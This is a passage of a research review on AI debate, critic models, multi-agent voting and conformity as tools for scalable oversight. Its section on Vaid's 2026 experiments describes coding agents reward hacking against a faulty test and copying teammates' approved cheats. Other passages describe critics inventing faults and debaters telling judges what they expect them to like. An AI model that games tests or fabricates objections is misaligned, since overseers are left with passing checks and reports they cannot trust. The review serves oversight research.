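The same team had reported mostly negative results in February 2026, when Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. They then changed the format and dropped several datasets because the answer keys were unreliable or the models already solved nearly everything. Those are good reasons to drop a dataset, but a team that tries several formats and many datasets is more likely to find a favourable combination by luck. A replication by someone else would be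 valuable.

### What the critic must know and the judge must do

According to Elasky and colleagues, two conditions separate the critic-judge pairs that benefited from those that didn't. The critic has to classify solutions more accurately than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge has to try to verify the objection, whereas the unsuccessful judges only summarised it.

A weak critic can still help a judge that does badly alone. Based on the published error rates, the Opus critic caught about 49% of wrong solutions, and the gpt-oss critic caught about 47% on code. Only the Opus critic helped, because its judge was much worse alone. When that judge, Opus 4.5, saw only the answer to a puzzle, 21.0% of its verdicts were rejections of correct solutions. With the critic's opening message, that share fell to 0.8%, though the judge accepted wrong solutions slightly more often. So the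 critic's agreement helped this judge more than its objections did.

The best evidence for the first condition comes from an experiment that changed only the judge. When the larger Qwen model judged its own coding debates, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. The critic's messages were the same, but they helped the better judge less.

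For the second condition, a language model reviewed a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking. The three judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 88% of cases in both consultancies and full debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge checked in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. These two judges seem to have checked less when another agent appeared to have done it for them.

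Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Each pair met both conditions or neither, so the data can't show whether both are necessary. General ability might also explain the results, because more capable models tend to be better critics and more diligent judges.

There is also reason to doubt that the successful judges were really checking. The review figures cover only correct verdicts, so they omit every case where a judge accepted a false objection. These judges also scored within three points of the critic, as they would if they simply obeyed it. In the June post, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, since critics tend to fail on harder questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues themselves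 conclude that the judges were probably rubber-stamping. If so, most of the benefit came from deferring to a better classifier, which is useful only while the critic is trying to be accurate.

Telling a judge to check doesn't reliably fix this. The original instructions told judges to trace an example themselves and to distrust the proposer's defence of its own code. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score rose by about eight points and its debate score hardly changed. This halved debate's lead on that pair to 7.3 points. In one transcript under the original instructions, both agents correctly said a program worked. The judge overruled them on the grounds that a line would overwrite the last item in a list, but the line just above prevented that. The same instructions did help the gpt-oss judge, partly by keeping its verdicts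 in a readable format.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar trade-off when AI judges used an incomplete record to look for faults in documents. Warning three of the judges about the record, or giving it less authority, led them to catch most of the faults they had missed, but also brought back their false alarms. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting their own reading, without weighing the two case by case.

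### What rebuttals added

In the three original pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Leaving the rebuttals out cut the cost by half to three quarters. Rebuttals changed many of the smallest Qwen judge's verdicts, mostly from rejection to acceptance, but didn't measurably improve its accuracy.

This doesn't refute the theory behind longer debates. In the dispute over a company's payments, each round narrowed the argument until the judge could check a single item. Here the critic could name a failing input in its first message, and the judge could read the whole program. Rebuttals may matter more for arguments too long to attack in one step. They could also help during training, which Elasky and colleagues didn't test.

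### Is a critic still an opponent if it may agree?

Julian Michael, who had worked on the 2023 experiments with human debaters, raised two objections in the comments on the June post. One was that the format sounded more like a "scaffolded grader", a judge with extra steps to help it, than adversarial debate. Michael thought research on supervising AI should test agents that really oppose each other.

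Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format is collaborative, because the proposer and the critic can both succeed if the solution is right and the critic says so. They chose this format to make the comparison with consultancy fair, since neither format then forces an agent to defend a falsehood. For future training, they proposed rewarding and penalising the agents when they disagree, giving nothing when they agree on a right answer, and penalising both when they agree on a wrong one.

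I think Michael is right about what the experiments can show. The 2018 argument for debate relies on one agent gaining when it exposes the other. A critic that may agree provides a second opinion, and the results show that a weak judge can benefit from one. They provide little evidence about a critic that would gain from misleading the judge. A reader of the post raised a related problem. The proposer, critic and judge all came from the same family of models, so they may miss the same errors.

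Michael's other objection was to macro-F1, which can give a judge a higher score merely for splitting its verdicts more evenly. When half the answers are right, a judge that guesses at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50 if it accepts half the answers and about 0.40 if it accepts 90%. (Michael gave 0.18 for the second case, which overstates the problem.) Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept, so macro-F1 could make debate look better than it is.

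The team answered by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted solutions as often as the real ones did. For the larger Qwen pair on code, these scores were 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about one point against an observed difference of 14. They also used Youden's J, which is

share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

and equals zero for any judge that guesses at random. The advantage over consultancy remained significant in all five pairs where they had found one. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three original successes. The choice of measure therefore affects the size of the gain but doesn't create it.

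### Invented faults

Several years before these experiments, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a person had deliberately hidden. Reviewers who saw eight model-written critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers working alone. The share of reported faults that were valid was about the same with the critiques (71%) as without them (73%).

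They also found signs that models could recognise a flawed summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it. A protocol that accepts only explained objections may therefore miss some flaws that a critic can detect.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of code rather than summaries. They paid contractors to put subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and trained a critic called CriticGPT on people's ratings of its critiques. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who started from its critique and deleted what they disagreed with caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

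The team could control how many faults the critic reported. It wrote several critiques of each program, and a search procedure picked the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + (length setting × number of passages criticised)

A higher setting found more real bugs and more imaginary ones, and McAleese and colleagues said they didn't know the best balance. It depends partly on how many faults there are to find. They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people agreed only 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. The critic was still useful, since a second reviewer working without critiques rated such answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. But a judge that accepted every objection would have rejected many good answers.

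By late 2025, OpenAI was using a critic of this kind in its daily work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes automated code review as a check on programs that people no longer have time to read thoroughly. In a talk on the same system, Trębacz said that it reviewed every code change proposed inside the company and that 80% of the reactions to it were positive. Positive reactions show that programmers liked the comments, but not necessarily that the comments were right. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much.

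Newer critics still invent faults. In Elasky and colleagues' puzzle experiments, a critic worked out the correct grid, misread the proposer's identical grid as containing a 7, and repeated the accusation after the proposer quoted the row back. False objections affected at most 1.7% of puzzle solutions, compared with 3.0% to 10.7% of code solutions. The researchers suggest that a false claim about what a program does is easier to make plausible because the judge doesn't run the program.

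An invented fault does more harm if the answering model accepts it without question. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a geometry problem that a model correctly answered with 17. A reviewer wrongly objected that the count must be smaller, and the model changed its answer to 7. Weak reviewers also restated wrong arguments in polished language and declared them correct.

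An objection that looks invented can still be valid. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 criticisms of scientific papers that matched nothing in the answer key. Only 13 were factually wrong. Another 67 were valid or plausible points that were missing from the key or recorded there less specifically, and 20 repeated limitations already stated in the papers. The paper classified its own system's output, so these counts may be generous. Still, experiments that count every unmatched objection as an error probably make critics look worse than they are.

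A critic's history with a problem can also affect its verdict. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), AI agents worked on open mathematical problems. A critic that had followed the work on one problem accepted seven intermediate versions of a proof. A fresh critic rejected all seven, and human referees later judged the proof incomplete. But on another problem, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although the referees found it correct apart from minor revisions.

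### Assigned and sincere objections

The critic in the invented example objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Its objection therefore makes the odds that an answer is wrong eight times higher, before the judge reads the reasons. If the critic is told to object every time, its objection no longer changes those odds, though its reasons may still help the judge.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) shows how easily a critic can slip from one state into the other. After an earlier user asked for harsh criticism, an AI agent saved a note to prioritise finding faults. Without such a note, the model praised a sound business argument for rejecting a false choice, and in ten attempts it never called that move a straw man. With notes of this kind, it did so in all ten. A later reader who didn't know about the note could easily mistake the criticism for a sincere assessment.

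Models can also argue badly for the side they're assigned. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a plan to have people who couldn't program judge debates about code. The researchers dropped the project in that form, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus didn't argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. A judge might do well in such an experiment only because one side argued badly.

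Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether sincerity makes AI debaters more persuasive on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They asked four models for their views repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. The models then argued both for and against their stated views before a weaker AI judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for those views.

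The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the support is weak because the questions have no agreed right answers. In debates, the judge also picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the judge and the debaters share many opinions, a model defending its own view will often be defending the judge's view too, and will win for that reason.

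Two of their other results complicate the case for sincere objectors. When another model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant, so clarity and relevance aren't signs of sincerity. And when models could choose a side after being given a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they often switched to the judge's side. A critic that is free to agree may therefore still say what it expects the judge to like rather than what it believes.

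Research on human groups gives some reason to prefer sincere dissent. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter led people to find more and better solutions than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. But those experiments measured how well people thought after hearing dissent, while a judge deciding whether a program works has a narrower task.

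For that task, the critic's motive matters less if the objection comes with something the judge can test. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires a critic to supply a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, and counts the objection only if a verifier upholds it within a fixed budget of effort. If agent B says that a function crashes on an empty list, the judge can check by running it on one, whether B believed the objection, was assigned to make it or was guessing. A critic may also object that an answer leaves out steps a verifier would need. This lets a critic challenge an argument whose flaw it can't locate, but it could also cause a correct answer to be rejected because it was badly explained.

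## Do agents correct one another when no judge decides?

Agents without a judge correct some of each other's mistakes, but they also talk each other out of right answers. On most tests, a vote among independent answers works at least as well and takes less compute. Whether an exchange helps depends on how many agents start out right, whether they make the same mistakes, and whether they change their answers because of an argument or because they are outnumbered.

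### Answer, read, revise, vote

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual procedure for multi-agent debate in 2023. Copies of one model explain their answers, and each copy then updates its answer using the others' reasoning "as additional advice" before the final vote.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used this procedure on school maths problems like this one. One party venue charges $200 plus $5 per guest for food. Another charges $25 per guest with food included. How many guests make the two cost the same? The answer is 10. Suppose agent A gets this right, while B and C forget the food charge and say 8. A vote at this point would give 8. The exchange can correct the group's answer if B and C read A's working and notice the food charge, but it can also remove the only right answer if A sees that it is outnumbered and switches to 8.

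Du and colleagues reported gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. Those models are now several generations old. They compared the group with a single agent, so the group had the advantage of several attempts at each question.

### Spending the computation on a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate. They had five copies of a model answer each question and counted the votes before and after the copies read one another's answers. The first vote always takes less compute than the full debate, because the debate includes it. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests.

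| Model | One agent | Vote on five first answers | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Debate beat a single answer in most of these averages but never beat the early vote. For Qwen, the whole gap between debate and the early vote came from arithmetic, where the early vote was right 99% of the time and the vote after two rounds of debate 76%. On the other six tests, the two votes were level at about 73%. Debate still lowered Llama's accuracy on those six by about two and a half points.

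Other researchers have found much the same. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies, multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 points below repeated sampling or a baseline with a matched budget, and they did worse on average in eight of the nine. In one of those nine studies, an early re-test by Smit and colleagues (2024), debate-based systems beat repeated sampling in only 21% of comparisons, by the audit's count. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent as many thinking tokens as a whole debate used, and it matched or beat the debate.

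*Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that debate had no advantage over nine independent votes on MMLU. It covered 23 models and four tasks besides MMLU. On common-sense questions, a single agent scored 72.6%, debate 78.3% and nine votes 80.6%. On school maths, debate and voting tied at about 91%. On biographies, one of the tasks where Du and colleagues had seen gains, debate raised the share of correct claims by only one percentage point. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange, and further rounds added nothing.

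The same researchers tried to improve debate by making the agents differ. Giving each agent its own personality lowered accuracy, and giving three agents nearly the same personality lowered it most, by four to seven points. Teams of different models corrected more wrong majorities than teams of identical models, but they scored about one point lower than a vote among the same mix of models.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* also found a technical fault that may affect other studies. Long debates had exceeded the amount of text that some models can read at once, without triggering an error message. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to a tie. Some of the earlier negative results could therefore be partly due to agents not receiving the whole debate.

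The most favourable recent result comes from logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave three agents puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and some may do either. Each agent first solved the whole puzzle alone, then the group discussed one character at a time. The group's success rate rose from 17.3% to 69.3% on puzzles with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% on puzzles with eight.

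These gains look larger than they are. On the four-character puzzles, the average agent had solved 35.3% alone, twice as many as the initial vote, so that vote was an unusually poor baseline, perhaps because two weak agents could outvote a strong one. A more capable model also broke ties, and the discussion gave every agent many more chances to think, with no comparison that held computation equal. Tie-breaking can't explain the whole gain, because the average agent's own success rate rose to 77.1%. Debate may work better when agents go through a problem in small steps than when they swap complete answers, but a lone agent taking the same steps might also have improved.

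### Why an exchange can leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model that represents an agent's belief as an urn of balls. Suppose three agents each have an urn with seven balls marked 10, the correct answer, and three marked 8. To answer, an agent draws a ball at random and puts it back, so at first each agent has a 70% chance of being right. Each agent then looks at all three answers, including its own, and adds a ball marked with each answer to its urn.

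On average, 2.1 of the three answers are right. Each urn then holds an average of 9.1 right balls out of 13, which is 70% again. More generally, suppose an agent has S balls, of which a share p is right, and it hears n answers that are each right with probability p. Its expected new share is

(S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Some groups will drift towards the right answer and others away from it, but over many questions these drifts cancel out, however many rounds there are.

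The exchange can still harm the vote. Before it, the chance that at least two of three independent agents are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

Afterwards all three urns contain the same new balls, so the agents are more likely to be wrong together. In this example, a vote after one exchange is right 78.0% of the time. If the urns start with the same proportions but a tenth as many balls, so that agents are easier to sway, the vote is right 74.5% of the time. Each agent is still right 70% of the time in both cases.

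The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears. This condition holds for identical agents that all read one another's answers, but it can fail if agents hear only some of the others or differ in ability. In the model, when agents of mixed ability all hear one another, each moves towards the group's average. The group's average accuracy rises if the weaker agents are easier to sway and falls if the stronger ones are.

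A more doubtful assumption is that agents respond only to how many others gave each answer. In the model, A's reminder about the food adds one ball to B's urn, just as an unexplained "10" would. But the point of exchanging arguments is that a good one might count for more than a bare vote. If explanations of right answers persuade agents even slightly more often than explanations of wrong ones, accuracy should rise with each round. The theorem covers only the case where agents treat arguments as votes, so it doesn't show that arguments are useless.

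In a theory by Hu and colleagues (2025), an agent's answer depends on a hidden concept that it infers from the discussion. Under their assumptions, a debate can end with a better answer than the initial vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this theory with the urn model. The two results are compatible because they describe agents that respond to messages differently.

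Choi and colleagues checked their model by tracking the five agents' average accuracy from round to round. It stayed roughly flat on most tests, as the model predicts, but on formal logic the Qwen agents' average fell from 49.4% in round one to 40.5% in round five. The published averages also seem to start after the first exchange, leaving out the agents' independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found nearly all the change in that first exchange, so flat accuracy afterward supports the model less than it appears to.

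They then tried two ways of steering agents toward correct answers. When agents that had found the right answer were not allowed to abandon it, Qwen's average after three rounds rose from 71.1% to 82.6%. This method needs an answer key, so it only shows how much accuracy agents lose by giving up right answers. A practical version, in which agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time, reached 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the early vote.

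Exchanging messages should have a clearer advantage over voting when agents hold different evidence, because a vote can't combine facts held by different agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent reads the same material, their messages can't add information about the answer and can only help agents make better use of what they already have. Suppose instead that three agents each know whether a different switch is on, and the question is whether an odd number of the three are on. One or two agents can only guess, but all three together can be certain.

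Agents don't always pool evidence successfully. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence needed to answer multiple-choice questions among several agents, debate beat a vote that used less compute. But although the group had all of the evidence it needed, debate did worse than a placebo in which agents received messages with mismatched content, and worse than guessing among the four options.

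### When everyone makes the same mistake

The 78.4% figure assumes that A, B and C make their mistakes independently. If they are always wrong on the same questions, their vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as one agent alone. Debate can't help with those questions either, because no agent has the right answer.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same model several times which of two responses was better and took a majority vote. They measured the correlation between errors across votes, where 0 means that mistakes are independent and 1 means that they always coincide. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. One small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

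Their formula for predicting a vote's accuracy from this correlation came within one percentage point on average, while the usual formula for independent votes was off by eight or nine. Applied to three agents that are each right 70% of the time, it gives:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of a vote among three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.1 | 76.2% |
| 0.3 | 73.2% |
| 0.66 | 70.6% |
| 0.97 | 70.0% |

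Adding agents barely helps if their errors are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.66, even an unlimited number of agents would reach only about 71% accuracy, whereas nine independent agents would reach 90%. Yang and colleagues also tried juries of different models, which were less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. Using models from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence.

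The correlation must depend heavily on the task. Using five answers from Choi and colleagues' small Qwen model raised its accuracy on arithmetic from 81% to 99%, which would be impossible with correlations like those Yang and colleagues found. Arithmetic slips probably vary from one attempt to the next, while a mistaken preference between two responses tends to recur. Anyone planning to use several agents as a check could easily measure the correlation on a sample of questions with known answers before running a debate.

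### Persuaded or outnumbered

Wynn and colleagues recorded how agents in groups of three changed their answers, using GPT-4o-mini, the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and the still weaker Mistral-7B. The table compares the vote before and after two rounds of debate for some of their groups.

| Group | Common-sense questions | MMLU | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8% | 81.4 → 82.2% | 94.0 → 94.4% |
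| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4% | 82.8 → 80.8% | 93.4 → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4% | 65.8 → 58.8% | 90.2 → 87.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8% | 40.0 → 28.0% | 61.0 → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4% | 57.8 → 63.4% | 86.8 → 90.2% |

All ten groups tested got worse on the common-sense questions. Seven got worse on MMLU, but six improved on school maths. Debate may work better for maths because an agent can check each step of another agent's working, whereas a common-sense question offers little to check. Many of the differences are only a point or two, which could be chance with 100 questions and five repetitions.

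Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found the opposite. Counts like these depend on how many agents were right to begin with, so they say little by themselves about how well agents respond to arguments. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple formula for this. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability c, a right agent becomes wrong with probability h, and a share p of the agents is right. Then

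change in p = (1 − p) × c − p × h

and the exchange lowers accuracy whenever p is above c / (c + h).

If c is 30% and h is 10%, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts with 50% of its agents right gains ten percentage points in the first round, while one that starts with 90% right loses six. The second group gets worse even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its answer as a right one. Debate is therefore riskiest among agents that are usually right, which are the agents people want to deploy.

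The formula treats c and h as fixed, but Wynn and colleagues found that an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. This could be conformity, where an agent changes its answer because of which agents, or how many, hold each answer. It could also be persuasion, since an isolated agent reads more arguments for the other side. Telling the agents that they would be rewarded only for correct answers didn't reliably stop them from abandoning right ones, and in many cases they abandoned them more often. If they were conforming, it wasn't because they had been told to value agreement.

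Wu and colleagues tried to separate the two by having another model rate each argument in the logic puzzles for soundness. Agents that followed the well-rated arguments were right more than 90% of the time, while the rate for agents that didn't was mostly below 55%. This fits the idea that successful correction comes from persuasion, but the rating model probably gave better ratings to arguments for right answers. If so, following a well-rated argument would nearly guarantee a right answer, whatever the agent's reason for following it.

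Their figures on majorities are harder to dismiss. Agents that started in a correct majority finished the round with the right answer over 97% of the time. When an agent shared a wrong answer with the majority, the best model, gemini-2.5-flash, corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, and a smaller version did so in only 3.6%. These rare corrections raised the group's final accuracy more than any other kind of change. Puzzles on which the agents began with no clear majority also tended to end better, perhaps because the agents had no majority to follow.

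The order in which agents speak affects who follows whom. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three models assign blame in 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit. In one arrangement, two models gave their verdicts at the same time, read each other's reasons and then judged again. When GPT-4.1 was paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of disputes and Claude changed its own in 28.2%. When GPT-4.1 was paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 0.6% for GPT-4.1 and 41.2% for Gemini.

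In the other arrangement, the models took turns, so later speakers saw earlier verdicts. GPT-4.1 now conformed much more than Claude, and the speaking order strongly affected GPT-4.1's verdicts. A model that rarely gives up a view it has stated may still adopt another model's view if it sees that view first. Simultaneous debates alone would have made GPT-4.1 look independent.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe this by giving each possible verdict a score, where a higher score makes the model likelier to choose it:

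score = model's usual preference + effect of the dispute + inertia + conformity × number of others who chose it

Inertia counts only if the model chose the same verdict in the previous round. This separates a model's tendency to keep its own answer from its response to other agents. It doesn't separate conformity from persuasion, because each verdict the model receives comes with an explanation. The disputes also have no agreed right answer, so the study shows which models change their verdicts but not whether they should.

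These findings favour collecting every agent's answer before any agent sees another's. The group can then use the early vote, which is often the best answer available, and can check later which agents abandoned a correct answer. Keeping the first answers also preserves the kind of disagreement that *Silent Dissent* found, which the final vote alone would hide.

### A rejected cheat can still spread

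An experimenter can test whether agents respond to a message's content or to the group's approval of it by keeping the content fixed and changing only the approval. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did this with cheating on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

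Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

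Adding one line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The code was identical, so this is good evidence that approval itself influences agents. But 68% is still high for a cheat labeled as a punished violation. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions instead, it approved only one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat cheated too.

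Agents may copy a rejected cheat because it shows them how to pass the faulty test, which every honest program had failed. In a separate experiment, showing agents working alone a successful cheat, without saying where it came from, raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. A reviewer can therefore catch errors almost perfectly and still fail to stop them from spreading.

This creates a problem for permanent records like the one in Mashayekhi's draft protocol, where nobody may delete a rejected claim. Investigators need that record, but other agents may pick up the error from it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading. If it did, that would be another reason to let working agents read only a selection from the full record.

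Objections from honest teammates did help, especially when they came before the system had approved the cheating. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning when the cheat had no label.

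### One member that never gives way

A persistently misleading agent can make a group's vote less accurate without persuading anyone. Suppose three agents vote on a yes-or-no question. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If one of them is instead always wrong, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 49% of the time. The drop is smaller in a larger group. With nine such agents, making one always wrong lowers the vote's accuracy from 90% to 81%. These figures assume that the other agents ignore the misleading one, and accuracy would fall further if it influenced them.

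Vaid measured that influence in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 other planted agents always worked honestly. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

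The planted agent was probably not the only cause. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, and in a separate experiment, seeing honest teammates fail the test also raised cheating, to 14%. One bad member can have a large effect or none, depending on the task. On the second problem that Vaid tried in these networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

An agent can worsen a group's results without deliberately misleading it. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, adding one Mistral agent to two much stronger GPT agents left the group slightly worse after debate on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, although the GPT agents could always outvote it.

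### When checking is nobody's job

The agents in these experiments all worked on the same question. In many real teams, each agent builds one part of something larger, and an error may appear only when the parts come together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied such teams, made up of Claude models, in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, a manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average spending to no more than $1,000 per patient. No team could meet both goals, so each had to choose between them.

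Teams caught fewer cases than a single agent that built the whole program. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and one to five points lower for Sonnet 4.6 and the older Opus 4.1. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

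Srinivasan and colleagues then added mutual critique. Depending on the version, programmers reviewed one another's work, or separate reviewers or the manager reviewed it, and no part counted as finished until its reviewer approved it. None of these versions reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

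The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average lead on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

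Putting one programmer in charge of safety worked better than review. This safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. On the sepsis task, adding a lead raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over ordinary teams, though the results were uneven for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Combining a lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable arrangement and raised the share by 32 points. On the news task, this combination brought four of the five models within a few points of a single agent's result.

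These scores measure caution rather than correctness. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, at $4,000 a patient. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore aimed to match what a single agent chose, which makes sense only if that agent chose well. The safety lead also did more than a critic does. It could look at the whole program and fix problems, while a reviewer could only approve one part or send it back. Objecting to one programmer's work achieves little if that part works as intended and the program misses patients because of how the parts fit together.

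## Does asking for a reconciling position bring agents closer to the truth?

Asking two agents to reconcile their answers can help when one of them is right and can show the other why. But agents also settle on wrong answers, and a judge who sees them agree tends to accept their answer. In the main experiment on this question, weak judges reached better answers with reconciliation than with debate, but on average did slightly worse than if they had always trusted the more accurate agent. A third agent that writes the synthesis may also report an agreement that the two agents never reached.

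### Four kinds of synthesis

*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) gives the example of a small city that must decide whether to close two blocks of a downtown street to cars. Agents advising the council might disagree about a fact, such as whether the shops would lose sales, or about values, such as how much inconvenience to drivers a pleasant square is worth. A crux is the specific premise or step that a disagreement depends on. A synthesis of the agents' positions could take several forms.

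| Kind of synthesis | Will the shops lose sales? | Should the city close the street? |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between the claims | Yes, they will. | Yes, close it. |
| A compromise | They will lose half as much as the pessimist says. | Close it at weekends only. |
| A narrower claim that both sides accept | Shops selling heavy goods will lose sales. | Ambulances must still be able to get through. |
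| A statement of the crux | How many customers come by car? | How much extra walking is it fair to ask of people who can't walk far? |

Most factual disputes call for a choice, because one side is often right. For example, a function either crashes on an empty list or it doesn't, and there is no midpoint between the two claims. Compromise does work for some estimates. If two equally good agents estimate a number independently, the average tends to be closer to the truth than either estimate.

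On questions of value, people often want a compromise. The council is looking for an arrangement that merchants, residents and pedestrians can all accept, and no experiment could prove weekend closing false. An agent that chooses one side is deciding whose interests count for more, which is probably the council's job.

A narrower claim can suit either sort of question, but agents can always find something to agree on by asserting less. For example, the line about ambulances is true but doesn't settle anything about the street. A crux doesn't either, but the council can learn from it what to count or decide, so it is the best result available when the agents have no good reason to agree.

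### Letting the agents settle it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, designed a procedure in which agents try to resolve their dispute before a judge sees it:

1. Two agents answer a multiple-choice question separately and give their reasons.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasons. It lists every conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and says whose argument on that point is stronger.
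3. Each agent keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasons, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have had five turns.
5. The judge reads both final positions and gives an answer. It may reject an agreement it distrusts.

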